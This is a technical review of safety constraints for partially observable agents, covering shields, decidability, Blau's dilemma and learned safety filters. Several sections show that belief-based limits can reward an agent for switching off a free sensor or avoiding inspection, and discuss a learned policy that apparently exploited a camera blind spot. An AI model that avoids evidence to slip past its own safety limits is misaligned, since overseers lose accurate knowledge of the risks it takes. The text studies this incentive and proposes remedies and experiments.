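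Sheng and colleagues divided the last three tasks because computing a single region for the whole model took more than an hour. Division can make the shield more cautious. In one of their examples, a robot is on a square where moving east or south could take it into an obstacle. It can escape only by going back west into the previous room and then east again, repeating this until a two-square move carries it past the square where it started. The shield for the whole building allows this, but the divided shield treats the square as unsafe.

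The planner also represents its belief by a sample of possible states, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may miss an unsafe one. They started each run with 10,000 sampled states. A state with a one-in-a-million probability would be missing from such a sample about 99% of the time, and the shield would then treat it as impossible. Updating the support directly from the list of possible transitions avoids this problem.

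### What an algorithm can decide

Some questions about these constraints have no general solution, but an algorithm can always determine whether a policy exists that is certain to avoid the bad states and reach the goal. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, so solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. When the state is visible, the time grows only polynomially. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) proved the exponential lower bound for reaching a goal in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, and showed that the agent may need an exponential amount of memory.

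Deciding whether some policy can reach the goal with a probability above, say, 0.9 is harder. With no limit on the number of steps, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists two related problems that are also undecidable: approximating the best achievable probability, and deciding whether an agent can bring its probability of success as close to one as it likes.

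The difference arises because the planner needs to track only the support of its belief for an almost-sure constraint, but the exact belief for a probability threshold. There are finitely many supports, so a long enough plan must revisit one, and the elimination method eventually finishes. However, a plan may never return to the same exact belief. A search through longer and longer plans will eventually find a policy above the threshold if one exists. Otherwise the search may run forever, because a longer plan might always be slightly better.

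The problem becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed, because there are then finitely many histories to check. Many planners for chance constraints look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Undecidability rules out a method that always either finds a good policy or proves that none exists, but a planner may still find a good policy in a particular problem.

Asadi and colleagues show that all these questions can be answered in exponential time if the agent has some chance, on every visit to a state, of learning exactly which state it is in. Whenever the agent learns its state, the earlier history no longer matters, so plans of limited length are enough to approximate the best probability.

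### Where certainty is too much to ask

Almost-sure constraints are usually criticised as too cautious. Poupart and colleagues warned that a crash can rarely be ruled out completely. The rover, for example, gives up tunnel A permanently because of a risk that more readings could make arbitrarily small. Carr and colleagues observed a similar loss in the refuelling task, where the shield made the robot turn back to recharge whenever it might run out of fuel. In very short episodes, the shielded robot never reached its goal, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by taking the risk. The difference faded in longer episodes because the shielded robot had time for more attempts.

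The guarantee also depends on the model's list of possible transitions. Carr and colleagues show that for a rule that only forbids bad states, the list must include every transition that occurs, but it may also include some that never do. If the agent must also reach a goal, their guarantee requires the list to be exact, because a transition that exists only in the model could make an unreachable goal seem reachable.

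Errors in perception can break the guarantee without warning. Suppose the rover's designer believes the sensor never misses rocks, when in fact it is right only 80% of the time. The shield would let the rover into tunnel A after every "smooth" reading, and the rover would damage its wheels in 10% of runs. The designer could instead list every error the sensor might make. But a neural network that interprets camera images can confuse almost any two states, in which case the support hardly ever shrinks. Filters built on learned image models are subject to the same kind of error.

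### Allowing for uncertain perception

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, bring back probabilities but do not assume they are known exactly. Their method applies when the designer knows how the system moves but has to estimate perception errors from labelled examples. For each true state and possible observation, they compute a range likely to contain the probability of that observation in that state. The result is an interval POMDP, a model whose observation probabilities are ranges.

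Many beliefs can now fit the same history. After each observation, the shield uses linear programs to compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every state. These bounds include every possible belief, but may also include some impossible ones. The shield permits an action only if a second shield, designed for an agent that sees the true state, would allow it with probability at least β under every belief within the bounds.

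Suppose tests show only that the rover's sensor is right between 75% and 85% of the time in either kind of tunnel. After the sensor reads "smooth", the probability that tunnel A is smooth is between 0.75 and 0.85. The rover may enter if β is 0.7 but not if β is 0.8, although a single estimate of 0.8 would just have met the second requirement.

Scarbro and Mangal tested this on four tasks, with 200 simulated runs each. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a runway, with error rates from real perception data. CartPole is a balancing task, and the other two are versions of the obstacle and refuelling tasks. A run could fail, end safely, or get stuck because the shield blocked every action. The table compares their method with a support-based shield and with one that uses a single estimated belief. For the two shields with a threshold, it shows the setting with the fewest failures.

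| Task | Support only: failed, stuck, safe | Single belief: failed, stuck, safe | Range of beliefs: failed, stuck, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 9%, 91%, 0% | 35.5%, 15.5%, 49% | 25.5%, 21.5%, 53% |
| Obstacles | 1%, 99%, 0% | 16%, 52.5%, 31.5% | 5.5%, 80.5%, 14% |
| CartPole | 1.5%, 0%, 98.5% | 1.5%, 0%, 98.5% | Too slow |
| Refuelling | Too slow | 0%, 84%, 16% | Too slow |

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield had no winning region, so it blocked almost every run from the start. It treats states with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.0001 alike, and with such unreliable perception there was always some possible state in which an action would be unsafe. The theory's guarantees apply only to agents that start inside a winning region, so these failures do not contradict it. In CartPole, where one observation almost identifies the state, the support-based shield did as well as the single-belief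 shield.

Using a range of beliefs reduced failures compared with a single belief, but it no longer enforces safety almost surely. Scarbro and Mangal guarantee only that, if the estimated ranges are correct, an agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an action approved by the second shield keeps the system safe for one step. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, this lower bound is only 36% over the 20 steps of TaxiNet. In the simulation, 66% of runs at that setting avoided failure. The method was also slow, taking 83 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet, compared with about 0.01 for a single belief.

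The best choice of shield depends on what happens when the agent gets stuck. When Scarbro and Mangal chose β to maximise the number of safe runs, the single-belief shield did better on TaxiNet, with 63% of runs safe, 36% failed and 1% stuck. The shield that used a range of beliefs had fewer failures but left more than a fifth of runs stuck. Fewer failures may be worth the extra stuck runs for an aircraft on the ground, which can stop and wait for help. But blocking all of an aircraft's actions in flight does not make it safe, because it cannot stop there.

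## Whether a constraint rewards an agent for not looking

Without a safety limit, free information cannot lower the average reward of an agent that maximises expected reward. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, explain this by comparing the plans available with and without the information. A plan for the rover assigns a tunnel to each sensor reading, and two of the four possible plans ("always take tunnel A" and "always take tunnel B") ignore the reading. Those two are the only plans a rover can follow without a sensor. Adding a sensor makes all four available, so the rover's best plan is at least as good as before.

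The reading is worth whatever the two extra plans add to the rover's average reward. If the rover loses 0.4 of reward for each unit of damage, both tunnels are worth 10 on average without a reading. With a reading, the rover can average 10.6 by entering tunnel A only after "smooth", so the reading is worth 0.6. If damage doesn't reduce the rover's reward, it always enters tunnel A and the reading is worth 0.

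The argument holds only on average, so a single reading can still mislead the rover into a worse choice. It also assumes a correct model, since an agent that trusts a biased sensor too much may do better without it. The agent must also be free to ignore the information or combine it with what it already knows. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) gives an example without this freedom, in which maintenance rules base repairs on the latest inspection result instead of a belief. Even under the best such rule, better inspections had negative value.

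### Blau's dilemma

Safety limits can also take away the freedom to ignore information. An early sign of this appeared in Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), which used chance-constrained programming, which finds the best decision that meets a requirement with at least a given probability. In Blau's example, sample information, such as a noisy test, had a negative expected value, and perfect information had an even lower value.

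The same pattern appears in an invented example. A clinic needs 10 doses of a medicine in an ordinary week and 100 in an outbreak, which has a probability of 10%. Each dose costs 1. The clinic must choose a single order size, and its probability of running short may be at most 10%. With no further information, it orders 10 doses and just meets this limit.

If the clinic gets a perfect forecast, and the rule applies to what the clinic knows after reading it, the clinic must order 100 doses in an outbreak week. Its average cost then rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, so the forecast is worth −9. A test that detects half of all outbreaks and never gives a false alarm would give an alarm in 5% of weeks, when the clinic must order 100 doses. In the other weeks, the probability of an outbreak is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%, so 10 doses are enough and the test is worth −4.5 overall.

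The table compares this with two other ways to discourage shortages. One applies the 10% rule to the clinic's whole plan before any information arrives. The other has no rule but charges the clinic 900 for each shortage.

| Information | Average cost, rule applied after the information | Average cost, rule applied once beforehand | Average cost, penalty of 900 per shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
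| Test that detects half of outbreaks | 14.5 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Perfect forecast | 19 | 9 | 19 |

The penalty leads to the same orders as the rule that applies after the information. If the probability of an outbreak is p, ordering 10 doses costs 10 + 900p on average and ordering 100 costs 100, so the larger order is better when p is above 10%. But with the penalty, the forecast is worth 81 instead of −9. The forecast prevents all shortages in both cases. This lowers the expected cost under the penalty, but under the rule there is no benefit to having fewer shortages than the limit allows.

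This difference bears on the long dispute that followed Blau's paper. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) split the dilemma into two parts: the negative values, and perfect information being worth less than a sample. Charnes and Cooper also complained that Blau had only sketched the wider conflict between schools of statistics that his example was supposed to reveal. The dispute then spread to chance-constrained programming in general. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1981) called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (Charnes and Cooper, 1983) answered that Hogan, Morris and Thompson had analysed their own example incorrectly.

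Later papers debated whether a chance constraint can be replaced by a utility function, which scores each outcome so that the decision-maker can maximise the average score. If the two were equivalent, information could never have negative value. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used a utility function to study the value of samples and found none of Blau's anomalies. LaValle (1986), in *On the "Bayesability" of chance-constrained programming problems*, argued against the equivalence. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, replied that Jagannathan's problem was not equivalent to the original one, so the absence of anomalies in it did not refute Blau.

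Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, gave a counterexample to show that LaValle's criticism relied on a misstated result. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

The clinic example supports LaValle's main point that a penalty can lead to the same decision as a chance constraint at every belief and still give information a different value. It also shows that the negative value is not a mathematical paradox, because the forecast has a benefit that the clinic's costs do not include.

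Applying the rule once beforehand also makes the forecast valuable, but disturbingly, the value comes from ordering nothing when the clinic learns that an outbreak is coming. The clinic had already planned to run short in outbreak weeks, so it saves the cost of 10 doses. Ho and colleagues found this self-destruction under limits on the average cost.

### When a limit can make information harmful

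The clinic and the rover are examples of a more general rule. Take any plan that an agent could follow without a signal, and let c be its expected cost. If the agent receives the signal o but follows the same plan, let c(o) be the expected cost given that signal. Averaging over the possible signals gives the original cost:

Σₒ Pr(o) c(o) = c.

If the limit ĉ applies once, from the start, it requires only that c ≤ ĉ. An agent that receives the signal and ignores it has the same expected cost and reward as before, so any plan that met the limit without the signal still meets it. The best reward with the signal is therefore at least as high as without it. This assumes that receiving the signal does not add cost, reduce reward or change the world, and that the cost depends only on the true state and the action.

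If the limit applies again after every signal, then every c(o) must be at most ĉ. Suppose the plan uses up the whole limit, so that c = ĉ, and the signal changes the plan's expected cost. The values of c(o) then differ but average to ĉ, so at least one exceeds ĉ, and the agent can no longer follow the plan after that signal. Information has negative value if the agent loses more by giving up this plan than it gains from its new options.

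A limit of zero is an exception. Costs and probabilities of harm are never negative, so they average to zero only if each is zero after every possible signal. A plan that meets a zero limit before a signal therefore still meets it afterwards. Carr and colleagues require zero probability of reaching a bad state from the initial belief, so they do not need to repeat the requirement at later beliefs. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman note that setting an averaged limit to zero would ensure safety.

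The same reasoning applies to chance constraints, which limit a probability, because they can be written as limits on an average (*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, 2010).

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for decision-makers who know only a range of possible probabilities. Information can hurt them only when plans that ignore it are excluded.

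### The rover does better with its sensor off

The recursive constraint excludes such a plan in the cave. With a limit of 5, a rover that takes the reading must choose tunnel B after "rocky", so it earns 11 on average, with expected damage of 1. A rover that leaves its sensor off is allowed to enter tunnel A every time, which earns 12 with expected damage of 5. The best policy under the recursive constraint is therefore to decline the free reading. Declining it earns 1 more unit of reward but raises the probability of damaged wheels from 10% to 50%.

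The effect depends on the limit. The table compares the best policies with the sensor off and on. The last column gives the value of the reading when the same limit applies only once, from the start.

| Limit | Sensor off: reward, damage | Sensor on: reward, damage | Value of reading, recursive limit | Value of reading, limit from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
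| 4 | 10, 0 | 11, 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 12, 5 | 11, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 12, 5 | 12, 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a recursive limit of at least 2 but below 5, the rover may enter tunnel A only after a "smooth" reading, so it gains from looking. With a limit of at least 5 but below 8, it may enter without looking but not after a "rocky" reading, so it gains from not looking. Loosening the limit from 4 to 5 therefore permits extra damage and also means the rover would give up some reward to avoid a sensor that was previously useful.

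Even a sensor that gives the rover almost no information about the rocks can change whether a tunnel is permitted. Suppose the sensor is right only 51% of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 5.1 after "rocky" and 4.9 after "smooth". If the limit is 4.9, the reading is worth 1, because half the time it makes tunnel A permissible. If the limit is 5, the reading is worth −1, because half the time it makes tunnel A forbidden.

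A limit on the probability of damage at each belief creates the same incentive. If the rover cannot randomise, it does better with its sensor off for limits from 50% up to just below 80%. Randomising helps a little if the limit applies before the rover makes its random choice. With a limit of 50%, the rover can then enter tunnel A after "rocky" five times in eight and earn 11.625, still less than the 12 it earns with its sensor off. The range of limits for which it does better with its sensor off also widens, starting at about 36%, because it can randomise without the sensor too.

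Ho and colleagues assume the rover cannot decline the reading. A version of the problem still appears in their cave variant, where approaching tunnel A gives the rover a reading. Without the reading, the recursive constraint would permit the plan of always entering tunnel A, which earns 12. With the reading, the constraint forbids that plan, and the best policy takes the other route, which earns 10. The reading therefore lowers the rover's reward by 2 units and leaves its expected damage unchanged.

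### Owners who would rather not inspect

Structural engineers had described this incentive before Ho and colleagues proposed their model. Pozzi and colleagues study what they call epistemic constraints, rules that restrict an agent's actions according to its belief. A typical rule requires the owner of a structure to repair it once its probability of failure passes a threshold. An owner who cares less about failure than society does would prefer to wait longer. If the probability is just below the threshold, an inspection could push it above and force a repair that the owner considers unnecessary.

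A rule that forbids an action in a particular true state is equivalent to giving that action an infinite loss in that state, so the agent has an ordinary decision problem in which information cannot hurt. However, no assignment of losses to actions and states can represent a rule that depends on the agent's belief. Under such a rule, the owner's expected loss jumps when the belief crosses the threshold, and a noisy inspection can move the belief across it.

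In a worked example, Pozzi and colleagues find that the owner would pay up to 14% of the cost of a repair to prevent an inspection. The figure rises to 35% for an inspection that reveals almost nothing, when the probability is just below the threshold. An owner just above the threshold would pay as much to have the same inspection, hoping to avoid the repair. From society's point of view, owners therefore avoid some useful inspections and waste money on others.

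Pozzi and colleagues connect this with the legal difference between negligence and recklessness. Someone who knowingly exposes others to a risk usually faces a heavier penalty than someone who carelessly fails to notice it, so not knowing can be a legal advantage. They also cite an environmental clean-up whose managers took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

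*Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to POMDPs. In its example, a component is intact, damaged or failed. At each step, an intact component becomes damaged with probability 4%, and a damaged one fails with probability 12%. The owner notices a failure at once but cannot see damage without an inspection. A repair costs half as much as a failure for the owner and a quarter as much for society. Without inspections, society's best rule is to repair when the probability of damage exceeds 35%, but the owner would prefer a threshold of about 60%.

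An owner who never inspects can avoid preventive repairs. Each step without a failure is some evidence that the component is intact, which partly offsets the deterioration expected over time. After many such steps, the probability of damage therefore settles at one third, just below the 35% threshold, and an inspection could raise it above the threshold. Just below the threshold, a single free inspection is worth about −0.08 times the cost of a failure to the owner. The option of inspecting at every step is worth −0.16 times that cost on average.

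Li and Pozzi assume that the owner must share every inspection result with the regulator, so the owner can avoid information but cannot hide it. They find that the incentive to avoid information weakens if the rule accounts for future inspections. When inspections will continue, society can wait longer before requiring a repair. Society's best threshold rises to 44% with noisy inspections and 52% with more accurate ones, which brings it closer to the owner's threshold.

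### When the cost depends on what the camera shows

The rover and the owner both know the correct expected cost of their actions. An agent can also benefit from not looking when its cost is calculated from observations. The rover's observation cost applies only when it enters tunnel A after "rocky", so with its sensor off it can enter at no cost and earn 12. With its sensor on, it must avoid tunnel A after "rocky" to keep the observation cost at 0, and it earns 11. It cannot ignore the reading and enter anyway, because entering after "rocky" adds the observation cost. The rover earns more with its sensor off even if the limit is zero and applies only once, from the start.

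Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, produced a similar failure in a learned controller. They studied latent safety filters, which let a robot follow its usual policy until a learned model predicts danger, then switch it to a safety policy. The model turns camera images into a compact internal state and predicts how each action will change that state. A classifier labels the predicted states as safe or unsafe.

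Kim and colleagues simulate a vehicle, the thermal unicycle, that can steer and change speed on a flat surface with a round hot plate in the middle. Its temperature rises while it is on the plate and falls twice as fast once it leaves. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.8 counts as a failure. An infrared camera shows the vehicle's temperature at all times. An ordinary camera shows the effect of the heat only after the vehicle has left the plate, and the burnt colour remains even if the vehicle cools. They compare this to toast whose burnt side is visible only once someone turns it over.

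They trained one model on ordinary images and another on both kinds, using 4,000 trajectories of random driving. Both classifiers learned from labels based on the true temperature, but each could use only what its model had retained from the images. The safety policy then learned entirely from the model's predictions, by choosing actions that kept the lowest predicted safety score as high as possible.

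Kim and colleagues placed the vehicle on the plate, cool and stationary. The safety policy with both cameras accelerated off the plate before the vehicle overheated. The one with only the ordinary camera stayed and let the vehicle overheat. Its model detected overheating only after the vehicle had left the plate, so leaving seemed to lead to failure and staying seemed safe.

The usual measures of accuracy barely showed this. After five steps of images and actions, the model with the ordinary camera had an F1 score of 0.91 for judging whether the vehicle was currently safe, compared with 0.98 for the model with both cameras. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. For predictions 16 steps ahead, the scores were 0.93 and 0.97. The gap was much larger in how much the images revealed about safety. A single ordinary image removed an estimated 18% of the uncertainty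 about whether the vehicle was safe, compared with an estimated 91% for an infrared image.

An agent with the ordinary camera, a correct model and a long enough memory could infer that staying on the plate would eventually cause a burn, because the images show where the vehicle is and the temperature always rises on the plate. The failure came from what the learned model had retained and predicted, as well as from the camera's inability to detect temperature.

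The vehicle's policy chose the actions with the best predicted safety scores, and those predictions were wrong. This explains its behaviour more simply than deliberate concealment does. Although the behaviour looks like hiding evidence, nothing in the experiment suggests that the policy detected the burning and kept the vehicle on the plate to hide it. To test for deliberate concealment, researchers would have to give the agent the true temperature while still calculating its cost from the ordinary camera. If the agent stayed on the plate under this cost but left when its cost depended on the true temperature, it would be exploiting the camera's blind spot. Kim and colleagues' comparison cannot show this, because adding the infrared camera improved both the agent's information and the measurement of its safety.

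Kim and colleagues' simulation is strong evidence that a learned safety policy can make this mistake, but not that such policies often do. They designed the ordinary camera to have this blind spot, and they describe the vehicle's behaviour without giving a failure rate. A physical robot heating a pan of wax made a similar mistake with a real camera.

### Ways to remove the incentive

Applying the limit once, from the start, guarantees that free information never has negative value, provided that the cost depends on the true state. But it doesn't give the agent a reason to look. With a limit of 5, the rover earns 12 and causes expected damage of 5 with or without its sensor. A stricter limit gives the reading some value, but the rover may use it to choose when to cause the harm that the limit allows, as the clinic did with its forecast. Anyone who wants a warning to change what the agent does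 then faces the same problem that the recursive constraint was meant to solve.

Basing the cost on the true state deals with a different problem. The thermal unicycle's policy would then incur a cost for burning the vehicle whether or not the camera showed it. But the rover would still leave its sensor off under a recursive limit of 5, because the expected damage in that example already comes from the true state. A designer who uses both a recursive limit and an observation-based cost has two separate incentives to remove.

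A more direct remedy is to require the observation. If the rover has to take a reading, the recursive limit of 5 works as Ho and colleagues intended. Pozzi and colleagues note that building codes can require owners to collect data. A code could even prescribe a formula for the value of information and require owners to buy any inspection that costs less than that value, although Pozzi and colleagues expect this to be controversial.

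The requirement could also specify a minimum amount of information instead of a particular reading, as in the limits on information gain that Zhitnikov and Indelman describe. The rover's reading reduces its uncertainty about tunnel A from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so a required gain of 0.25 bits would make it look. The requirement must state what the information is about, because otherwise the rover could meet it by examining something unrelated to the rocks.

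*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* has one part of the controller steer the robot to gather information and reduce uncertainty, while other parts handle safety and reaching the goal. In simulations and in tests on space-robotics hardware, this design improved both safety and task performance compared with leading planners for constrained POMDPs. These results support separating the tasks, but the experiments compared whole controllers, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the information-gathering part.

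Required observations can use a lot of resources, and they help only if the agent makes them in time. Forcing the thermal unicycle to check its colour after it had burnt would not protect it. A designer also has to anticipate which sensors the agent might leave switched off.

Another option is to judge an agent that has not looked by what it could have learned. Before the rover enters tunnel A with its sensor off, the planner would check the limit against both readings the sensor could have given. Expected damage after a "rocky" reading would be 8, which exceeds the recursive limit of 5, so the rover could not enter without looking. The most it could earn would then be 11, by taking the reading. This rule resembles holding someone responsible for a risk they should have checked. It requires a list of the available sensors and their accuracy, but the rover does not have to take a reading if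 it is going to choose tunnel B anyway.

Pozzi and colleagues prefer to change the agent's incentives with penalties and subsidies. If an owner's costs match society's, then even without a threshold the owner will choose the repairs that society wants, and information has its usual value again. In the rover example, any penalty between 0.25 and 1 unit of reward per unit of damage makes it worthwhile for the rover to take the reading and enter tunnel A only after "smooth". However, a penalty does not guarantee a particular level of safety, and the designer must know enough about the agent's alternatives to set it correctly.

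### Measuring avoidance in trained agents

These examples show that an agent can benefit from not looking, but not how often trained agents learn to do this. Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to finding out, because looking itself often counts against the constraint. In the tiger problem, for example, each listen uses up some of the allowance, so an agent that listens less may just be saving its allowance for later.

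A better experiment would give agents a sensor that is free, takes no time and does not affect the world. Researchers would train one group under a limit that applies once, another under a limit that applies after every observation, and a third with no limit. In each of the first two groups, some agents would have costs based on the true state and others would have costs based on their observations. The researchers would record the true harm for every agent, whatever cost it received during training.

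The size of the limit should vary too. With true-state costs, the cave example predicts that agents under a recursive limit will use the sensor when the limit is 4, avoid it when the limit is 5 and have no reason to prefer either when the limit is 8. An agent that leaves its sensor off at every limit may not have learned how to use it. A dummy sensor with random readings would be another check. It gives no information about the rocks, so an agent that avoids it as often as the real one is probably not responding to what the real sensor might reveal.

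Researchers could measure the strength of the incentive by deducting a small amount of reward from agents that keep the sensor off. With a recursive limit of 5, a rover that has learned the best policy should still keep it off if the deduction is below 1. Researchers should also count avoidance per trained agent, not per run, since the same agent will tend to behave the same way across runs.

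## Whether a cost computed from a belief matches what happens

After a "smooth" reading, tunnel A has a belief cost of 2, but the actual damage there is either 0 or 10. The total of the belief costs matches the actual total on average if the beliefs are correct, but it can be badly wrong if they aren't.

### Why the averages agree

Let hₜ be the history at step t, bₜ the agent's belief and aₜ its action. Two conditions must hold:

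- The belief is the correct posterior, so bₜ(s) is the true probability of state s given hₜ.
- The agent chooses its action from the history alone, perhaps with a coin flip that has nothing to do with the hidden state. The choice of action then gives no further evidence about the state.

The average true-state cost, given the history and the action, is then the belief cost:

E[C(sₜ,aₜ) | hₜ,aₜ] = Σₛ bₜ(s) C(s,aₜ) = C(bₜ,aₜ).

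Averaging both sides over every history and action that the policy can produce gives E[C(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[C(bₜ,aₜ)]. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps gives

E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ C(bₜ,aₜ)].

The last step requires total costs to be finite, which holds if individual costs are bounded and either the run has a fixed length or γ is below 1. The result covers any policy that meets the two conditions, including one that takes needless risks or never gathers information.

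However, a single run can be far from the average. If the rover always takes a reading and then enters tunnel A, its damage is 0 or 10 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 5. Its belief cost is 8 or 2, with a standard deviation of 3, so logged belief costs vary less than the damage. The variance of the true cost is the variance of the belief cost plus the average variance of the true cost given the belief. Here, that is 25 = 9 + 16. A better sensor moves variance from the second term to the first, and with a perfect sensor the log would match the damage.

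This kind of variation mostly cancels out over many independent runs, but an error in the belief does not if every rover has the same wrong belief.

### How far a wrong belief can shift the cost

Suppose the agent's belief is b̂ and the correct belief is b. The bias in the cost of one step is

C(b̂,a) − C(b,a) = Σₛ (b̂(s) − b(s)) C(s,a).

The total variation distance between the beliefs, d(b̂,b) = ½ Σₛ |b̂(s) − b(s)|, is the amount of probability that must move between states to turn one into the other. Each unit that moves changes the average cost by at most the difference between the most and least costly states. Therefore

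|C(b̂,a) − C(b,a)| ≤ d(b̂,b) · (maxₛ C(s,a) − minₛ C(s,a)).

For example, suppose the designer thinks the rover's sensor is right 95% of the time, but it is right only 80% of the time. After "smooth", the rover gives rocks a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2. The distance between the two beliefs is 0.15 and the costs range from 0 to 10, so the bias is at most 1.5. The actual bias is also 1.5, because the rover computes a cost of 0.5 instead of 2. The bound is always exact with two states. With more states it can be loose, since confusing two states with the same cost adds no bias.

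After a "rocky" reading, the rover overestimates the damage, computing 9.5 instead of 8. If it always entered tunnel A, the two errors would cancel, and both the predicted and the real average would be 5. But a planner chooses to enter when the predicted damage is low. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.25, it would enter after every "smooth" reading and never after "rocky". It would predict average damage of 0.25, but the real average would be 1, four times the limit. Under a limit of 4, the rover would also enter after most "rocky" readings. Because it overestimates the damage in those cases, the real average would be only slightly above the limit, at about 4.16.

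Errors can build up over a long run. If the average distance between the beliefs is at most ε at every step and the costs differ by at most D, the total discounted belief cost that the agent records is off by at most εD / (1 − γ). With ε = 0.15, D = 10 and γ = 0.95, this bound is 30. A forecast made before the run can be further off, because a wrong model also mispredicts the observations. An agent that forgets its older observations has a similar bias even if its model is right.

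### Models that are wrong where they have no data

A few test drives would reveal the error in the rover's sensor model. Errors in a learned world model, which predicts how a robot's actions will change its observations, are harder to find because they can occur in situations that nobody recorded. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that region, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A safety filter that relies on such predictions would let the car drive into the region.

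Seo and colleagues train several predictors on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Predictors tend to agree where they have had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so the filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. The method prevented failures in simulation and on a robot arm, including in a game of Jenga. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold so that most of the familiar data they held back from training pass. This limits false alarms, but it cannot guarantee that the filter will catch an unfamiliar danger, because the held-back data contain none.

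*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) corrects the safety estimate while the robot is running. The method uses incoming observations to estimate how wrong the world model's predictions are, then adjusts the safety estimate to make it less overconfident. This should help when errors show up in the observations early enough to act on, but the method cannot correct for a hidden danger that leaves the observations unchanged.

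### Samples too small to contain a rare danger

Even with a correct model, a sample of possible states, often called particles, can miss a rare dangerous state, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledged for their shields. Missing such a state also distorts a belief cost. Suppose a dangerous state has a probability of 0.001, and an action costs 10,000 in that state and nothing elsewhere. The action's true belief cost is 10, so the agent should reject it if the limit is 5.

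With 1,000 independent samples, there is a 37% chance that none is dangerous, in which case the agent computes a cost of 0 and accepts the action. There is another 37% chance of exactly one dangerous sample, which gives the correct cost of 10, and a 26% chance of more, which gives a cost of 20 or above. These estimates average 10, so they are unbiased before the agent chooses. But the agent acts only when the estimate is 0, and in those cases its real expected cost is still 10.

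A sampled belief that omits the dangerous state can be within 0.001 of the correct belief by total variation distance. The error in expected cost can still be large, because it can reach that distance multiplied by the range of the cost. Reducing the chance of missing the state to 1% would take about 4,600 samples.

Later evidence may not correct an estimate whose samples omit the dangerous state. Suppose an alarm always sounds in the dangerous state and sounds 1% of the time otherwise. After an alarm, the correct probability of danger is about 9%, and the action's belief cost is about 910. An agent with no sample of the dangerous state cannot increase that state's weight, so its estimate stays at 0 unless it draws new samples.

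A common remedy is to sample dangerous states more often and give each of those samples less weight. If 100 of the 1,000 samples are in the dangerous state, each with a weight of 0.00001, their total weight is still the correct 0.001. To do this, the designer has to know in advance which states are dangerous.

### States that leave out the danger

More samples cannot help if the agent's model of the world does not represent the danger. In a hand-built POMDP, the designer lists the hidden variables, so the agent can at least be uncertain about each one. A world model that learns its internal state from images may leave out a variable that matters. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, the study that includes the thermal unicycle, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish two ways this can cause harm. With an estimation gap, observations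 do not show whether a violation is happening now. With a prediction gap, a violation is obvious once it happens, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming.

One example of an estimation gap is a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. Using a filter trained with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Using a filter with only the ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

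Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps based on mutual information, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about something else. If X is an image and Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", it is

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes. On this scale, a useless image scores 0 and one that settles the question scores 1.

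Nobody can compute H(Y|X) directly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues estimate a bound:

1. Run images that the world model has not seen through its encoder, the part that turns them into its internal state.
2. Train a simple classifier to give the probability of each label from the encoded image, and correct its confidence using separate data.
3. Measure the classifier's average prediction error on further data as a cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

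The cross-entropy is never below H(Y|X) on average, so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information in the image.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, ordinary camera | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| Rice, ordinary camera | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 83.8% |

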